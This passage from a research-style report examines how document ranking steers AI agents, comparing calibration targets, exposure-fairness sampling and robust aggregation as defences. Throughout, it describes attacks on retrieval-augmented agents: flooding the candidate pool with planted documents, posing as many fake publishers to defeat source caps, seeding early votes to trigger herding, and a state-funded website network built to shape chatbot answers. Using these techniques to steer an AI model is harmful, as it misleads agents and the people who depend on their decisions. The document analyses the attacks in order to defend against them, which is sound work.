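That example also shows a weakness of KL divergence. Almost all of the MMR list's divergence of 0.92 comes from its lack of a neutral document. Replacing one of its four supporting documents with a neutral one would cut the divergence by 88%, to 0.11, but supporting documents would still outnumber opposing ones three to one. Such a list could easily steer an agent.

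Agrawal and colleagues use a different measure, the Wasserstein distance, which is how much of one distribution must be moved, and how far, to turn it into another. They chose it because it remains well defined when two distributions don't overlap. It also accounts for support being further from opposition than from neutrality. If we place the three stances at +1, −1 and 0, the MMR list is .6 from the target, and the swap reduces that by only a third, to .4. This score is probably more useful to a developer worried about steering.

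Steck's formula can also give more weight to the top of the list. With the position weights that nDCG uses, the quota's five documents, sorted by relevance, would count as 55% supporting and 30% opposing, even though each side has the same number. The greedy order above changes the shares to 49% and 35%. *Calibrated Recommendations for Users with Decaying Attention* (2023) develops algorithms for readers whose attention fades down a list. Equal weights seem fair for an agent that receives every document in full, but position weights suit one that sees a page of results and opens only a few.

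### What calibration costs

Steck tested the method on about 10 million film choices by 140,000 MovieLens users. To measure recall, Steck counted a film as relevant if the user had liked it and it had been held back from training.

| λ | Recall, top 10 | Divergence, top 10 | Recall, top 50 | Divergence, top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .209 | .677 | .464 | .185 |
| .5 | .199 | .274 | .464 | .141 |
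| .8 | .170 | .128 | .463 | .092 |
| .9 | .146 | .084 | .460 | .061 |
| .99 | .090 | .054 | .417 | .009 |

In lists of ten, equal weights removed 60% of the divergence and reduced recall by 5%. Getting close to the target reduced recall much more, by over half at λ = .99. Lists of 50 lost far less recall when calibrated, but agents usually receive five or ten documents, so the results for short lists are a better guide for them.

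Later studies disagree about whether calibration has to reduce accuracy. *Understanding Distribution Structure on Calibrated Recommendation Systems* (da Silva, Boaventura and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study in which precision rose. That study built its targets from viewers' original ratings, whereas Steck had reduced the ratings to a record of what each person liked. da Silva and Durão, who compared 1,092 combinations of recommender, divergence measure and weighting, also report better precision, using a formula that accounts for each user's rating habits.

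The broadest evidence comes from *Calibrated Recommendations* (da Silva and Jannach, 2025), a survey of 53 studies. Calibration lowered accuracy in some studies and raised it in others. In the only field test, Klimashevskaia and colleagues calibrated the popularity of items on a live service and promoted less popular items without reducing the click-through rate. In another study, with 500 participants, calibration led people to choose more low-budget and lesser-known films without lowering their opinion of the recommendations. The participants noticed the change only when the system told them about it.

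These results are hard to apply to AI agents. Of the 53 studies, 88% relied on records of past choices, mostly of films. A list scores well in such a test if it predicts what people already chose, which is an odd standard for an agent meant to find new information. The survey also warns that averages can hide users whose lists got worse.

None of the 53 studies had a language model as the reader, so none tested whether calibration reduces steering. The most relevant evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who tested a 2+2+1 quota and found that it removed most of the steering, but calibrating to a different target might not.

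### Does the conflict disappear for an agent?

Calibration may reduce accuracy partly because of how researchers measure accuracy. Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* that people use only a few of the items on a list. If a person can watch only one film in an evening, the list's value to them depends on its best film.

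In their model, the viewer wants exactly one genre tonight, romance with probability .7 or action with probability .3. Films in that genre have random values, and films in the other are worth nothing. Suppose the random values follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. If the viewer could use all ten films, ten romance films would be worth an average of 10 × .7 = 7.0, while seven romance films and three action films would be worth an average of 7 × .7 + 3 × .3 = 5.8.

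The answer changes if the viewer watches only the best film. The expected value of the best of *a* films is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*a*, so each extra film in a genre adds less than the one before. Ten romance films are worth 2.05. The seven-three mix is worth 2.37, more than any other split, so the most accurate list is also Steck's calibrated list.

The best mix depends on how the values vary. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best shares are proportional to the square roots of the probabilities, or about 60% romance and 40% action. If a few films are vastly better than the rest, the best mix includes more of the favourite genre. With evenly spread values and a list of 100 films, the best mix is about the same whether the viewer watches one film or 36.

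The argument seems to hold for an agent that reads a whole list of products and buys only one, because a list with several kinds of product is more likely to include a good one.

The model works less well for an agent that reads five documents and draws a conclusion from all of them. Taken literally, it would then favour five documents of the same kind. Peng and colleagues caution against reading their result as a case for uniform lists, since the model leaves out some reasons for variety. A very important one here is that a document on the other side of an argument may show the agent it was wrong, whereas a film in the wrong genre is worthless to the viewer. A fifth document making the same case also adds very little. The model accounts for neither effect, so it can't settle how varied an agent's evidence should be.

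### One pool, four targets

The choice of target can matter more than the choice of algorithm. The table shows what the greedy method selects from the same ten documents for four targets, with λ = .9. The last target is based on an invented staff survey in which 25% of employees support a full return to the office, 55% oppose it and 20% are undecided.

| Source of the target | Target (supporting / opposing / neutral) | Documents selected | Mean relevance |
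|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's reading history | 80 / 0 / 20 | d1, d2, d3, d4, d7 | .920 |
| The candidate pool | 50 / 30 / 20 | d1, d2, d3, d6, d7 | .912 |
| Equal shares for each side | 40 / 40 / 20 | d1, d2, d6, d8, d7 | .894 |
| The staff survey | 25 / 55 / 20 | d1, d6, d8, d9, d7 | .846 |

The lists contain between zero and three opposing documents, yet each is close to its own target, and the first has a divergence of exactly zero. Whoever sets the target can therefore steer the agent without changing the ranking algorithm or the documents. A low divergence score is evidence of a fair selection only if the developer can also defend the target.

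### The reader's history

Steck took the user's history as the target, which makes good sense for matters of taste. If someone has chosen small independent hotels four times out of five, an agent booking their next trip should probably see a similar mix.

Even for people, history can be a poor guide to what they want now. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2025) describes how Spotify replaced a target based on the past 90 days of listening. The new system learns which mix of music and podcasts people respond to, depending on circumstances such as the time of day or the device. In a live test, people were 36.6% more likely to play the podcasts they were shown, and total listening rose by 1.28%. The test had no uncalibrated version, so it shows only that one target beat another. A target learned from engagement would also be risky for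 an agent, because the system would learn to supply whatever the agent already tends to open.

An agent may not have stable tastes to match. On Moltbook, a forum site for agents, even the best methods that Li and colleagues tested placed only about 2.4% of the forums an agent joined next in their top ten suggestions. Even among agents with at least 100 recorded posts and comments, a standard personalised method that learns each user's tastes found 0.24% of the forums, compared with 0.84% for one based on which forums share members. Using the agents' written descriptions of themselves improved the results by almost nothing. Li and colleagues suggest that many agents keep little memory between sessions and that their owners rarely specify what they should read.

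The Moltbook study predicts forums, not stances, so it can't show whether a target based on history would preserve earlier steering. The first row of the table, which uses the mix in Usman's office-leaning feed, shows how it could. If an agent had read only that feed, its target would include no opposing documents. Adding one could only make its calibration worse, so one slanted month of reading would set the pattern for the next.

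Steck was aware of this danger for people and proposed blending the history with a broader distribution:

new target = β × (broad distribution) + (1 − β) × (history)

The broad distribution could be an even split or the average over all users. If an even three-way split got one-fifth of the weight, the opposing share of the agent's target would rise from zero to about 7%. That would be enough for the best-calibrated list of five to include one opposing document, because KL divergence heavily penalises a list that omits a category in the target.

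### The candidate pool

The mix in the pool is the easiest target to compute. Unlike a fixed quota, it can follow the evidence, because it changes when sound new research changes the balance of the pool.

But the ranker can't distinguish new research from planted documents. If someone plants ten supporting documents in the office pool, the supporting share rises from 50% to 75%, and the opposing share falls from 30% to 15%. The ranker will then use this new mix as its target.

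In a list of five, the ranker would still pick three supporting documents, one opposing and one neutral despite this flood, because leaving out a category would be penalized more than slightly over-representing it. Longer lists have less protection. In a list of ten, the closest match would go from five supporting, three opposing and two neutral documents to seven, two and one. A large enough flood would push the other categories out of the short list too.

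Removing near-duplicates before calculating the target would help only against the crudest floods. If the ten new documents were all rewordings of one text, they would count as one, and the supporting share would rise only to 55%.

### Equal shares and false balance

If each side gets an equal share instead, adding documents to one side can't move the target, and nobody has to estimate the right mix. Equal shares also suit questions of values, on which neither side is simply mistaken.

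When a question has a factual answer, equal shares can create false balance, which *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines as presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence or a clear consensus favours one of them. It often results from applying to facts the journalistic habit of giving both sides a hearing, which is sound for opinions.

Suppose a clinic asks its agent whether a treatment works. The agent will read four trials from a pool of 20 equally good ones, of which 18 found a benefit and two did not. If the ranking gives each side an equal share, the agent reads both negative trials but only two of the 18 positive ones. Each negative trial is then nine times as likely to reach the agent as each positive one, and the agent could easily conclude that researchers are evenly divided.

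Measured against a 90/10 target, the even list has a KL divergence of .36, almost the same as the .37 for a list of four positive trials and no negative ones. A list of three positive trials and one negative comes closest to the target, at .07.

Even the 90/10 target, which counts trials, makes sense only if the trials are equally good. If each positive trial had 100 patients and each negative one had 10,000, weighting by patients would make the target 92% negative. Steck's formula allows such weights, but someone with medical knowledge has to choose them.

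It's not clear how readily language models turn an evenly split list into a falsely balanced answer. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that none of the three models it tested shifted towards false balance when users expressed scepticism about science. In Llama, language asserting the scientific consensus nearly tripled, and Mistral didn't change reliably. But the pressure came from what users said rather than what the models read, and a model that doesn't shift in response to a sceptical user might still give a falsely balanced answer after reading an evenly split set of studies. Usman's finding that balanced dossiers changed models' choices is a reason to test this before relying on equal shares for medical questions.

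### An outside reference

The remaining option is to take the target from outside the system, such as from a survey of experts, a systematic review or an opinion poll. The main advantage is independence, since neither a flood of documents nor the agent's past reading can change the result of a poll. Da Silva and Jannach describe a precedent in recommender systems, a method that combines each user's own target with one set by domain experts.

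Agrawal and colleagues argue that the target should be public opinion, so a system should represent views in proportion to how common they are rather than give every view equal space. They limit this to questions about opinion. More evidence about the US corporate tax rate should lead towards one answer, while more evidence about what small-business owners think of tax policy should give a clearer picture of how their views differ. A system that settles on one answer to the second question misrepresents those owners.

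Many decisions involve both kinds of question. A company considering an office attendance policy might ask whether attendance raises output, which is a factual question, and whether staff would resent the policy, which is a matter of opinion. A poll of staff is weak evidence on the first but close to ideal for the second. An agent would do better to research the two questions separately, with a different target for each, than to use one mix of stances for the whole decision.

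A developer who uses an outside target also has to explain why these experts or members of the public are the right people to ask, and whether they answered the question the agent now faces. In the invented example, a survey of managers might give nearly the opposite mix to the staff survey.

For most questions, no suitable poll or review exists. Agrawal and colleagues fall back on estimating public opinion from the documents in the collection, and they acknowledge that this fails if the collection is a biased sample. In practice, their target then comes from the collection itself, so flooding the collection can shift the target too.

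Outside targets also go out of date. Agrawal and colleagues propose a system that treats opinions as fixed, although they note that views on shopping platforms and social media can shift within days. If a company surveyed its staff about their commute and then moved its office across town, the survey would still give the ranker a precise target, but that target would reflect opinions about the old commute.

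## Exposure fairness: sharing the agent's attention among sources

Calibration needs a target mix, and whoever sets the target can steer the agent. Exposure fairness requires only that documents or sources of similar merit receive similar shares of the reader's attention, so nobody has to label stances or decide how much space each side deserves. Someone still has to decide what gets an equal share. Giving one to each document is the obvious choice, but it helps anyone who can flood the pool with documents.

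### A small gap in relevance, a large gap in attention

Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, define a document's exposure as the attention it can expect, given the positions where the ranker might put it:

Exposure(d) = Σ (probability that d is in position j) × v(j), summed over all positions j

Here v(j) is the fraction of readers who look at position j. In their example, an employer sees a ranked list of six job applicants. The three men have relevance scores of .80, .79 and .78, and the three women .77, .76 and .75, so sorting by relevance puts all the men first. If attention fades down the list at the rate nDCG assumes, the men's average exposure is .71 and the women's is .39. A difference of .03 in relevance has cost the women 45% of the exposure the men get. (Singh and Joachims give the loss as 30%, but their formula gives 45%.)

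The effect is harsher when the reader is an agent. *Towards Fair RAG* (Kim and Diaz, 2025) assumes that a language model pays equal attention to everything in its prompt and none to anything below the cutoff, so v(j) is 1 for the top *k* positions and 0 after that. In the ten-document example, d5 has an exposure of 1 and d6 has an exposure of 0, although their relevance is almost the same (.91 and .88).

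*Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (Diaz, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) proposes that equally relevant documents should get equal exposure on average when the same query is repeated many times. A fixed ranking can't achieve this because it always puts the same one of two equally relevant documents first, so the ranker has to vary its rankings.

Exposure fairness can make lists more varied, but Singh and Joachims explain that its purpose is to give rights to the people or items in the ranking, whereas diversity is meant to serve the reader better. The two goals can conflict, as they do for the near-duplicates d1 and d2. MMR drops d2 because the agent would learn almost nothing new from it. Under exposure fairness, d2's author should get about as much attention as d1's, because the two documents are about equally relevant.

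Exposure fairness and diversity overlap mathematically. Diaz and colleagues show that a common measure of topical diversity is equivalent to one part of their fairness measure if the groups to be treated fairly are topics. Whether a fair ranking is also balanced therefore depends on which groups it treats fairly.

### Drawing a ranking at random

The usual way to vary the rankings is Plackett-Luce sampling, which works like a raffle in which more relevant documents hold more tickets. Kim and Diaz's version has four steps:

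1. Rescale the relevance scores so that the lowest in the pool becomes 1 and the highest becomes 2.
2. Raise each rescaled score *s* to the power α.
3. Draw one document, using the probabilities below.
4. Remove it from the pool and draw again, until the list has *k* documents.

Probability of drawing d = exp(s_d^α) / Σ exp(s_i^α), summed over the documents i still in the pool

The parameter α sets how random the ranking is. At α = 0, every document has the same chance of being drawn, and as α rises, the ranking approaches the ordinary order of relevance. The table shows the first draw from the ten documents about office work.

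| α | Chance that d1 comes first | Chance that the first document supports the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 13% | 60% |
| 2 | 19% | 76% |
| 4 | 59% | 99.7% |
| 8 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Sampling a ranking takes about as long as an ordinary sort, because adding a suitable random number to each score and then sorting gives the same result. Diaz and colleagues also tried a cruder method, swapping random pairs of documents in a finished ranking. For the same amount of fairness, Plackett-Luce sampling kept more relevance because it uses the scores.

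Randomness weakens a curator who can only change the scores. At α = 0 such a curator has no influence, because the draw doesn't depend on the scores. But this also discards the ranker's information about relevance. In the ten-document example, this lowers mean relevance only from .93 to .853, because even the worst document is on topic. In a pool of mostly weak matches, the agent would mostly read weak matches.

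### Equal shares for documents, sources or groups

With uniform sampling (α = 0), each of the ten documents has an exposure of .5. On average, the agent reads 2.5 supporting documents, 1.5 opposing ones and 1 neutral one, the same proportions as in the pool.

If someone now adds ten more supporting documents, each of the 20 documents has an exposure of .25, and 15 of them support the policy. The agent then reads an average of 3.75 supporting documents and only .75 opposing ones. Treating every document identically has most benefited the party that wrote the most, because every extra document has the same chance of being read. If the ranker sorted by relevance instead, extra documents would help only if they scored high enough to be selected.

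Giving sources equal shares can fix this, but only if sources are hard to fake. Suppose the ten original documents come from ten publishers, and all ten new ones come from an eleventh. If each publisher can have at most one place on the list and all have the same chance of getting one, the average number of supporting documents rises only from 2.5 to 2.73. But if the eleventh publisher releases each document under a different name, the ranker counts 20 publishers and the average is 3.75 again.

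Singh and Joachims describe a rule that equalises *average* exposure per document across groups, while a version from Diaz and colleagues equalises each group's *total* exposure. If the groups are three stances, the first rule still gives more total exposure to a stance with more documents, but the second gives each stance a third, however many documents it has.

| What gets an equal share | Supporting documents, original pool | Supporting documents, ten added |
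|---|---|---|
| Each document | 2.50 | 3.75 |
| Each source (one publisher adds all ten) | 2.50 | 2.73 |
| Each source (ten fake publishers add one each) | 2.50 | 3.75 |
| Each stance, by average exposure | 2.50 | 3.75 |
| Each stance, by total exposure | 1.67 | 1.67 |

Only the approach in the last row fully withstands the flood, and it amounts to calibrating to an even three-way split. It therefore needs stance labels and a chosen target, which exposure fairness seemed to avoid.

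A source cap alone also doesn't prevent one-sided results when publishers agree. If d1 to d5 come from five different publishers, a relevance ranking with a limit of one document per publisher still returns all five.

When Singh and Joachims gave men and women equal average exposure in their hiring example, the quality of the ranking (its DCG, which is nDCG before the final division) fell only from 3.819 to 3.803. But equal exposure ignores relevance, so it would produce the same ranking if the women's relevance scores were .03, .02 and .01, and about every second applicant on the list would then be unsuitable. Singh and Joachims also discuss making exposure proportional to relevance, which protects the reader better.

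### One decision from one draw

All these figures are averages over many rankings. Averages are much more useful to a publisher, whose documents come up in thousands of searches, than to an agent, which may decide once, from a single list.

Of the 252 ways to choose five of the original ten documents, 21 include no opposing document, so a single uniform draw has an 8% chance of leaving out the opposing side. After the flood, the chance is 40%. The agent can't tell from the list whether an opposing side was left out.

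Leaving the slant to chance still has the advantage that nobody can aim it at a particular decision. But someone running a campaign may not need to, because if thousands of agents ask about office work, shifting the average slant is enough.

An agent could reduce the role of luck by repeating the decision over several draws and going with the majority, but this helps much less if someone has flooded the pool. Suppose the agent wrongly favours the policy whenever its list has no opposing document, and otherwise decides well. With five independent draws, the majority is wrong about 0.5% of the time on the original pool. On the flooded pool it is wrong 32% of the time, compared with 40% for a single draw.

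Repetition also takes more computation. With five draws, the model runs five times and reads 25 documents, whereas it could read the whole original pool of ten in one run. Repeated draws make more sense when the pool is too large for one prompt. Researchers need even more draws to measure exposure reliably. Diaz and colleagues used 50 rankings per query and Kim and Diaz used 100, though Kim and Diaz expect a deployed system to draw only one.

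A system would also have to make the draws independent. Singh and Joachims recommend giving the same user the same ranking whenever they repeat a query, so that results stay consistent. An agent that repeated a query would then get the same unlucky list.

### The effect on answers

Kim and Diaz tested how randomised ranking affects a language model's answers. They combined three retrievers with four language models to make twelve systems, and ran them on seven tasks in which the model retrieves items from a user's history, such as academic papers or news articles. Each system answered every query from 100 sampled rankings of five items. They repeated this with α at 1, 2, 4 and 8.

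They measured unfairness as disparity, the sum of the squared exposures. For the ten documents about office work, a fixed ranking has a disparity of 5 × 1² = 5, and uniform sampling has 10 × 0.5² = 2.5. Kim and Diaz rescaled the measure so that uniform sampling scores 0 and a fixed ranking scores 1.

The paper gives full results for two of the tasks, one classification and one text generation, and reports similar trends on the rest. With a little randomness (disparity from .8 up to 1), all twelve systems matched or beat their fixed-ranking scores on text generation, and eight did on classification. When sampling was close to uniform (disparity below .2), every system did worse on both tasks, and 21 of the 24 losses were statistically significant. The largest loss on text generation was .15, for a system that scored .449 with a fixed ranking. The 96 comparisons at disparities of .2 or more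 produced ten significant gains and one significant loss.

Moderate fairness therefore caused little loss in answer quality and sometimes improved it. Kim and Diaz suggest two reasons. Documents with high relevance scores can be distracting, and a fixed ranking may always put a useful document in a position where the model fails to use it.

However, the test was easy, because about 31% of the items available for the text generation task were useful, so even a random list usually contained one or two. Randomness would hurt results much more on a question with one relevant document among thousands.

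The models also used a smaller share of the five listed items as the rankings became fairer, according to a separate model that checked which items supported each answer. A source can therefore get its fair share of places in the prompt without influencing the answer.

The language models were Flan-T5 and Flan-UL2, which are old and weak by current standards. Three studies from 2026 use newer models, although none tests a current frontier model.

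### Equal exposure does not ensure equal results

*Who Benefits from RAG?* (Dehghan and McDonald, 2026) examines fairness to the people asking questions, testing whether retrieval helps equally across different kinds of subjects, such as popular and obscure or old and recent ones. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B wrote Wikipedia-style articles from titles, and titles from articles, using ten documents from one of three retrievers. The three datasets covered cities, geography and military history, with 548 queries and about 307,000 documents in all.

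Retrieval usually improved the average result but widened the gap between the best- and worst-served groups. For example, when Gemma's geography articles were scored by their overlap with the real articles, the gap between subjects of different popularity grew from 8.3 points to 20.8 with one retriever. There were exceptions, such as a test of title writing in which retrieval cut Gemma's gap from 10.8 points to 1.6.

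A group's share of the retrieved documents was sometimes positively correlated with its accuracy and sometimes negatively. Groups that the model already handled badly had more room to improve, even with few documents of their own. Dehghan and McDonald observed these correlations without changing any group's exposure, so their study can't show what equal exposure would do.

*Towards FairRAG* (Tikoo, 2026) compared four rankers over 320 trials in which GPT-4o mini had to name up to five influential people in a field. The collection held 4,800 Wikipedia biographies, half of women and half of men. The "forced" ranker aimed to fill about half of its five places with women. The "representative" ranker used Plackett-Luce sampling but kept adjusting the odds to give women half of the exposure, with higher positions counting for more.

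| Ranker | Women's share of exposure | Women's share of cited sources | Names correctly cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance only | 12.5% | 13.4% | 86.5% |
| Plackett-Luce | 9.4% | 11.0% | 77.9% |
| Forced | 29.2% | 35.1% | 87.5% |
| Representative | 52.3% | 63.0% | 61.0% |

Ordinary Plackett-Luce sampling did not help women. It gives similar chances to documents with similar scores, so if the scores favour men, the lists will too. The same would happen with stances if a retriever scored supporting documents higher, perhaps because they share the query's wording.

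The representative ranker reached its target, but the model then cited sources correctly much less often. Tikoo attributes this to the less relevant documents that the ranker promoted. The forced ranker, which is the closest to a stance quota, more than doubled women's exposure without reducing citation accuracy. The study was small and used one fairly weak model, and correct citation is a narrow measure of quality, so the exact losses in citation accuracy may not carry over to other systems.

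### Unequal inputs for a balanced answer

In a third study, *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026) aim for fair answers instead of equal exposure. They argue that fair-ranking methods don't transfer directly to RAG, because the fairness of the model's output is what matters there, and the documents are only a means to that output.

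The study gave four open-weight models 200 political questions, each with a liberal and a conservative answer to choose between, and 220 questions about occupations, each with a man and a woman as the possible answers. A conservative or female choice scores +1, a liberal or male choice −1, and a refusal 0. The model's lean is the average of these scores.

The researchers first varied which group supplied the document at each position and recorded the model's choices. They then fitted a simple formula to the results:

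lean = w₁ × E₁ + w₂ × E₂ + … + w_k × E_k + b

E₁ is the average slant of the documents in first place, from −1 to 1, and w₁ is how strongly the model responds to that position. The constant *b* mostly reflects the model's own lean. On the political questions, the formula explained 90 to 99% of the variation in the model's answers across combinations of documents that the researchers had held back. This is strong evidence of steering, because changing only the documents moved the answers in a predictable direction.

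Their system, FARO, then picks documents from the 20 best matches for each question. It keeps total relevance as high as possible while holding the predicted lean between −.1 and .1. The table gives results for lists of five. Relevance is scaled so that the five best matches score 100% and the five worst score 0%.

| Model | Political lean, before → after | Relevance kept | Gender lean, before → after | Relevance kept |
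|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −.250 → +.040 | 99.9% | −.664 → −.132 | 98.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | −.135 → −.130 | 100% | −.418 → −.250 | 97.2% |
| Mistral 7B | −.365 → +.080 | 89.3% | −.495 → −.155 | 91.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −.420 → −.040 | 87.7% | −.482 → −.091 | 95.3% |

FARO reduced the lean in every case, though barely for Gemma on politics, where the formula wrongly predicted that the lean was already small enough. With ordinary retrieval, Gemma refused about a third of the political questions, which makes its lean harder to interpret.

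The political collection was evenly split between liberal and conservative statements, but every model leaned liberal. Without any documents, Qwen's lean was −.80. To bring that lean close to zero, FARO has to give conservative documents more than an equal share. Equal exposure and balanced answers can therefore conflict, and a developer has to choose between them.

FARO needs a group label for each document and enough documents from both groups. It balances the groups only on average across a set of questions, so individual answers can still be one-sided.

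### Does equal exposure reduce steering?

None of these studies gave a model mirrored selections and compared its decisions with and without a fair ranker. No published study appears to have set out to test exposure fairness as a defence against steering. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of RAG attacks and defences, sorts defences by whether they act on retrieval, re-ranking, generation or the tracing of bad sources. A fair ranker would be a re-ranking defence, and researchers could test it against the same attacks as the other defences.

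Yang and colleagues incidentally came close to testing exposure fairness. They compared their stance quota with a random choice from the top 20 documents, which is the same as Plackett-Luce sampling with α = 0 over those documents and so gave each one equal exposure. The random choice removed about a fifth of the steering, far less than the quota did.

The modest result makes sense because a random choice stops the planted documents from gaining extra places through high relevance scores, but still gives them a share of the list in proportion to their number. Giving each source, rather than each document, equal exposure might work better, but this is untested.

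### Many accounts, one argument

A source cap is based on the assumption that a message is more dangerous when one source repeats it than when many sources send it. Some people worry instead that an argument is more persuasive when it seems to come from several independent accounts. Usman and Williamson (2026) tested this in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, using groups of 12 agents that posted, voted and updated their opinions over six rounds. They ran 448 trials across four questions about platform policy and seven open-weight models.

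In one condition, a single hostile account argued for one side. In another, four accounts made the same argument in different words. Either way, each agent saw one hostile post and four ordinary ones in every round after the first, for a total of 60 views of hostile posts per trial.

The four accounts had no reliable advantage over the single account, and the differences were small. On a scale from −3 to 3, the four accounts moved opinions .057 points further in the four main models (95% confidence interval −.009 to .125) and .040 points less in three larger models (−.113 to .035).

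This suggests that a ranker should limit how often an agent sees an *argument*, not just how often it sees an account. A cap of one place per account would stop a single account from filling four places, but four accounts could still fill them with the same argument. In this test, posts from four accounts were about as persuasive as posts from one.

However, no agent saw two hostile posts in the same list. A research agent might well read four apparently independent sources that agree, and might find them more convincing than four documents from one source. The study also kept the total number of views fixed, so it can't show how much capping that total would help.

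### Ranking by popularity

Popularity ranking is close to the opposite of exposure fairness, because items that already have attention get more of it. An early lead, won partly by luck, could become permanent.

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 13 models and 168,480 simulated agents. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents saw only the titles, in random order. Others also saw how many earlier agents had recommended each song, with the titles either in random order or sorted by popularity. The researchers ran each of the two conditions with visible counts eight times per model, resetting the counts to zero each time.

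Visible counts made every model's recommendations diverge from the choices its agents made independently. Sorting the songs by popularity increased the divergence in 12 of the 13 models, all except Claude Sonnet 4.6. The average increase was 65%. In all 13 models, when the list was sorted, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than the song's independent appeal did.

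People in a similar experiment from 2006 tended to correct early mistakes. In 15 of 16 groups, later choices matched the songs' independent appeal better than earlier ones. The language models did not consistently correct theirs. The comparison is rough because the people listened to real music and the agents read lyrics. More capable models followed the crowd less, and GPT-5 diverged about as much as people did when the list was sorted.

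These results are a good reason not to rank by popularity when agents' choices feed back into the ranking. A party that controls a few early votes could influence thousands of later agents without adding any documents.

Shuffling the titles for each agent gave every song the same chance at every position, so exposure was equal at that stage. The agents still herded because they could see the popularity counts. A developer who wants agents to judge items independently would have to hide those counts as well as shuffle the list.

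## When the protection fails: control of the ranker, the pool and the labels

A stance quota removed most of the steering in Yang and colleagues' experiment. But they ran the ranker themselves, and their collection held plenty of arguments on each side. An agent at work may have neither advantage. The case for protecting it by re-ranking rests on five premises:

1. The selection of documents moves the agent's decision.
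2. The candidate pool contains the missing side.
3. The re-ranker can tell sides and sources apart.
4. Whoever slants the selection does not control the re-ranker.
5. The agent's decision follows the corrected mix.

Experiments with slanted selections and quotas support premises 1 and 5 for many, but not all, of the models tested. Whether the other three premises hold depends largely on where the slant comes from.

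| Origin of the slant | Premise most at risk | Remedies that can act | Where they have to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider who adds documents | 3 (telling sides and sources apart) | Quotas and calibration to a fixed target; content diversity and source limits against copies and known networks | Between the retriever and the model |
| A lopsided corpus that nobody designed | 2 (the missing side is in the pool) | Quotas and calibration to a fixed target if one side is scarce; none if it is absent | After a wider search has added to the pool |
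| A platform that runs the ranker | 4 (an independent re-ranker) | All four, but only on items the platform releases | On the user's side |

### Eleven websites with one client

In August 2025, the Israeli government hired Clock Tower X, a consultancy run by Brad Parscale, a former campaign manager for Donald Trump. The contract called for "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". According to the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT*, the firm has since set up at least 11 websites, each with its own name and identity, including a law blog, two fact-checking sites and a site about Israeli technology. Parscale confirmed to the newspaper that the sites are meant to influence search engines and chatbots, and said they publish facts and correct false claims by Iran.

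Most of the sites average only a few hundred unique visitors a month, according to the Quincy Institute's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026). But in a June filing with the US Justice Department, Clock Tower X (2026) listed fees of $4.5 million a month from April to October, or $31.5 million in total, for its part in a campaign to combat antisemitism in the United States. The filing lists the fees as digital advertising, so it doesn't show how much went towards influencing chatbots.

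It is unclear how well this works. The Washington Examiner could not get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite any of the sites. But the Quincy Institute reports that disinformation experts who reviewed an analysis by the news outlet Drop Site concluded that the campaign is succeeding. Parscale's team also claimed success but declined to share data. None of this shows how much any agent's decisions changed. Drop Site also looked at the data used to train models. Re-ranking can't block influence through training data, because a re-ranker acts only on the documents a system retrieves.

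If an agent's search did return pages from all 11 sites, those pages could fill a list of five despite a limit of one place per website. MMR would prevent this only if the pages repeated each other. A stance quota would limit them to two places, provided its classifier labelled them correctly.

These sites are unusually easy to group because they disclose who runs them. Clock Tower X (2026) filed an article from one site with the Justice Department in February, and the article carries a notice that the firm distributes it "on behalf of the State of Israel". Software that read such notices could count all 11 sites as one source.

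Other operators are less open. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* describes the Pravda network, about 150 "seemingly independent" websites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. The network republishes material from Russian state media, officials and influencers. A near-duplicate filter might therefore catch several copies of one article that a per-website limit would miss.

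### Weak documents in the reserved places

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in 2025 that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of their answers. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) asked four chatbots 13 questions based on the network's claims, repeating each question to get 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported the false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda website. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for not separating answers that repeated a claim from those that flagged it as disinformation.

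The citations appeared almost entirely in answers to narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues call such gaps "data voids" and argue that the chatbots cited poor sources because nothing better was available, not because the flood of articles had worked. The study was small and tested chatbots that are now old. The two explanations are also compatible, since anyone who publishes millions of articles will fill many data voids.

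Stance quotas could lead an agent to treat known disinformation outlets as ordinary sources, as some chatbots did with these sites. Of the 34 answers that cited a Pravda website, four used it to support the false claim. About a third of the other 30 presented it as one of several "conflicting reports".

A quota could encourage the same mistake, because it fixes the number of documents on each side but not their quality. If all the opposing documents are poor, two of them still get places, and the agent reads two sound documents and two poor ones as if they were evenly matched. The relevance score won't prevent this, since a weak argument can match the query as well as a strong one. A developer could set a minimum standard and leave a place empty when no document meets it, but then someone has to judge reliability as well as stance.

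### Answering from each document separately

Robust aggregation limits the damage from planted documents by having the model answer from each document separately and then combining the answers, so one bad document can spoil only one answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested RobustRAG, the first version with a guarantee, mainly on lists of ten passages with one corrupted.

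On a multiple-choice question, each passage gets one vote. Suppose an attacker controls one of ten passages and the other nine split six to three in favor of the right answer. The attacker's vote can't change the winner, whatever the passage contains. In general, the result is safe if the winning answer's lead among the uncorrupted passages is larger than the number of corrupted ones. For questions with free-text answers, the system counts the keywords in the separate answers, discards the rare ones and has the model write a final answer from the rest.

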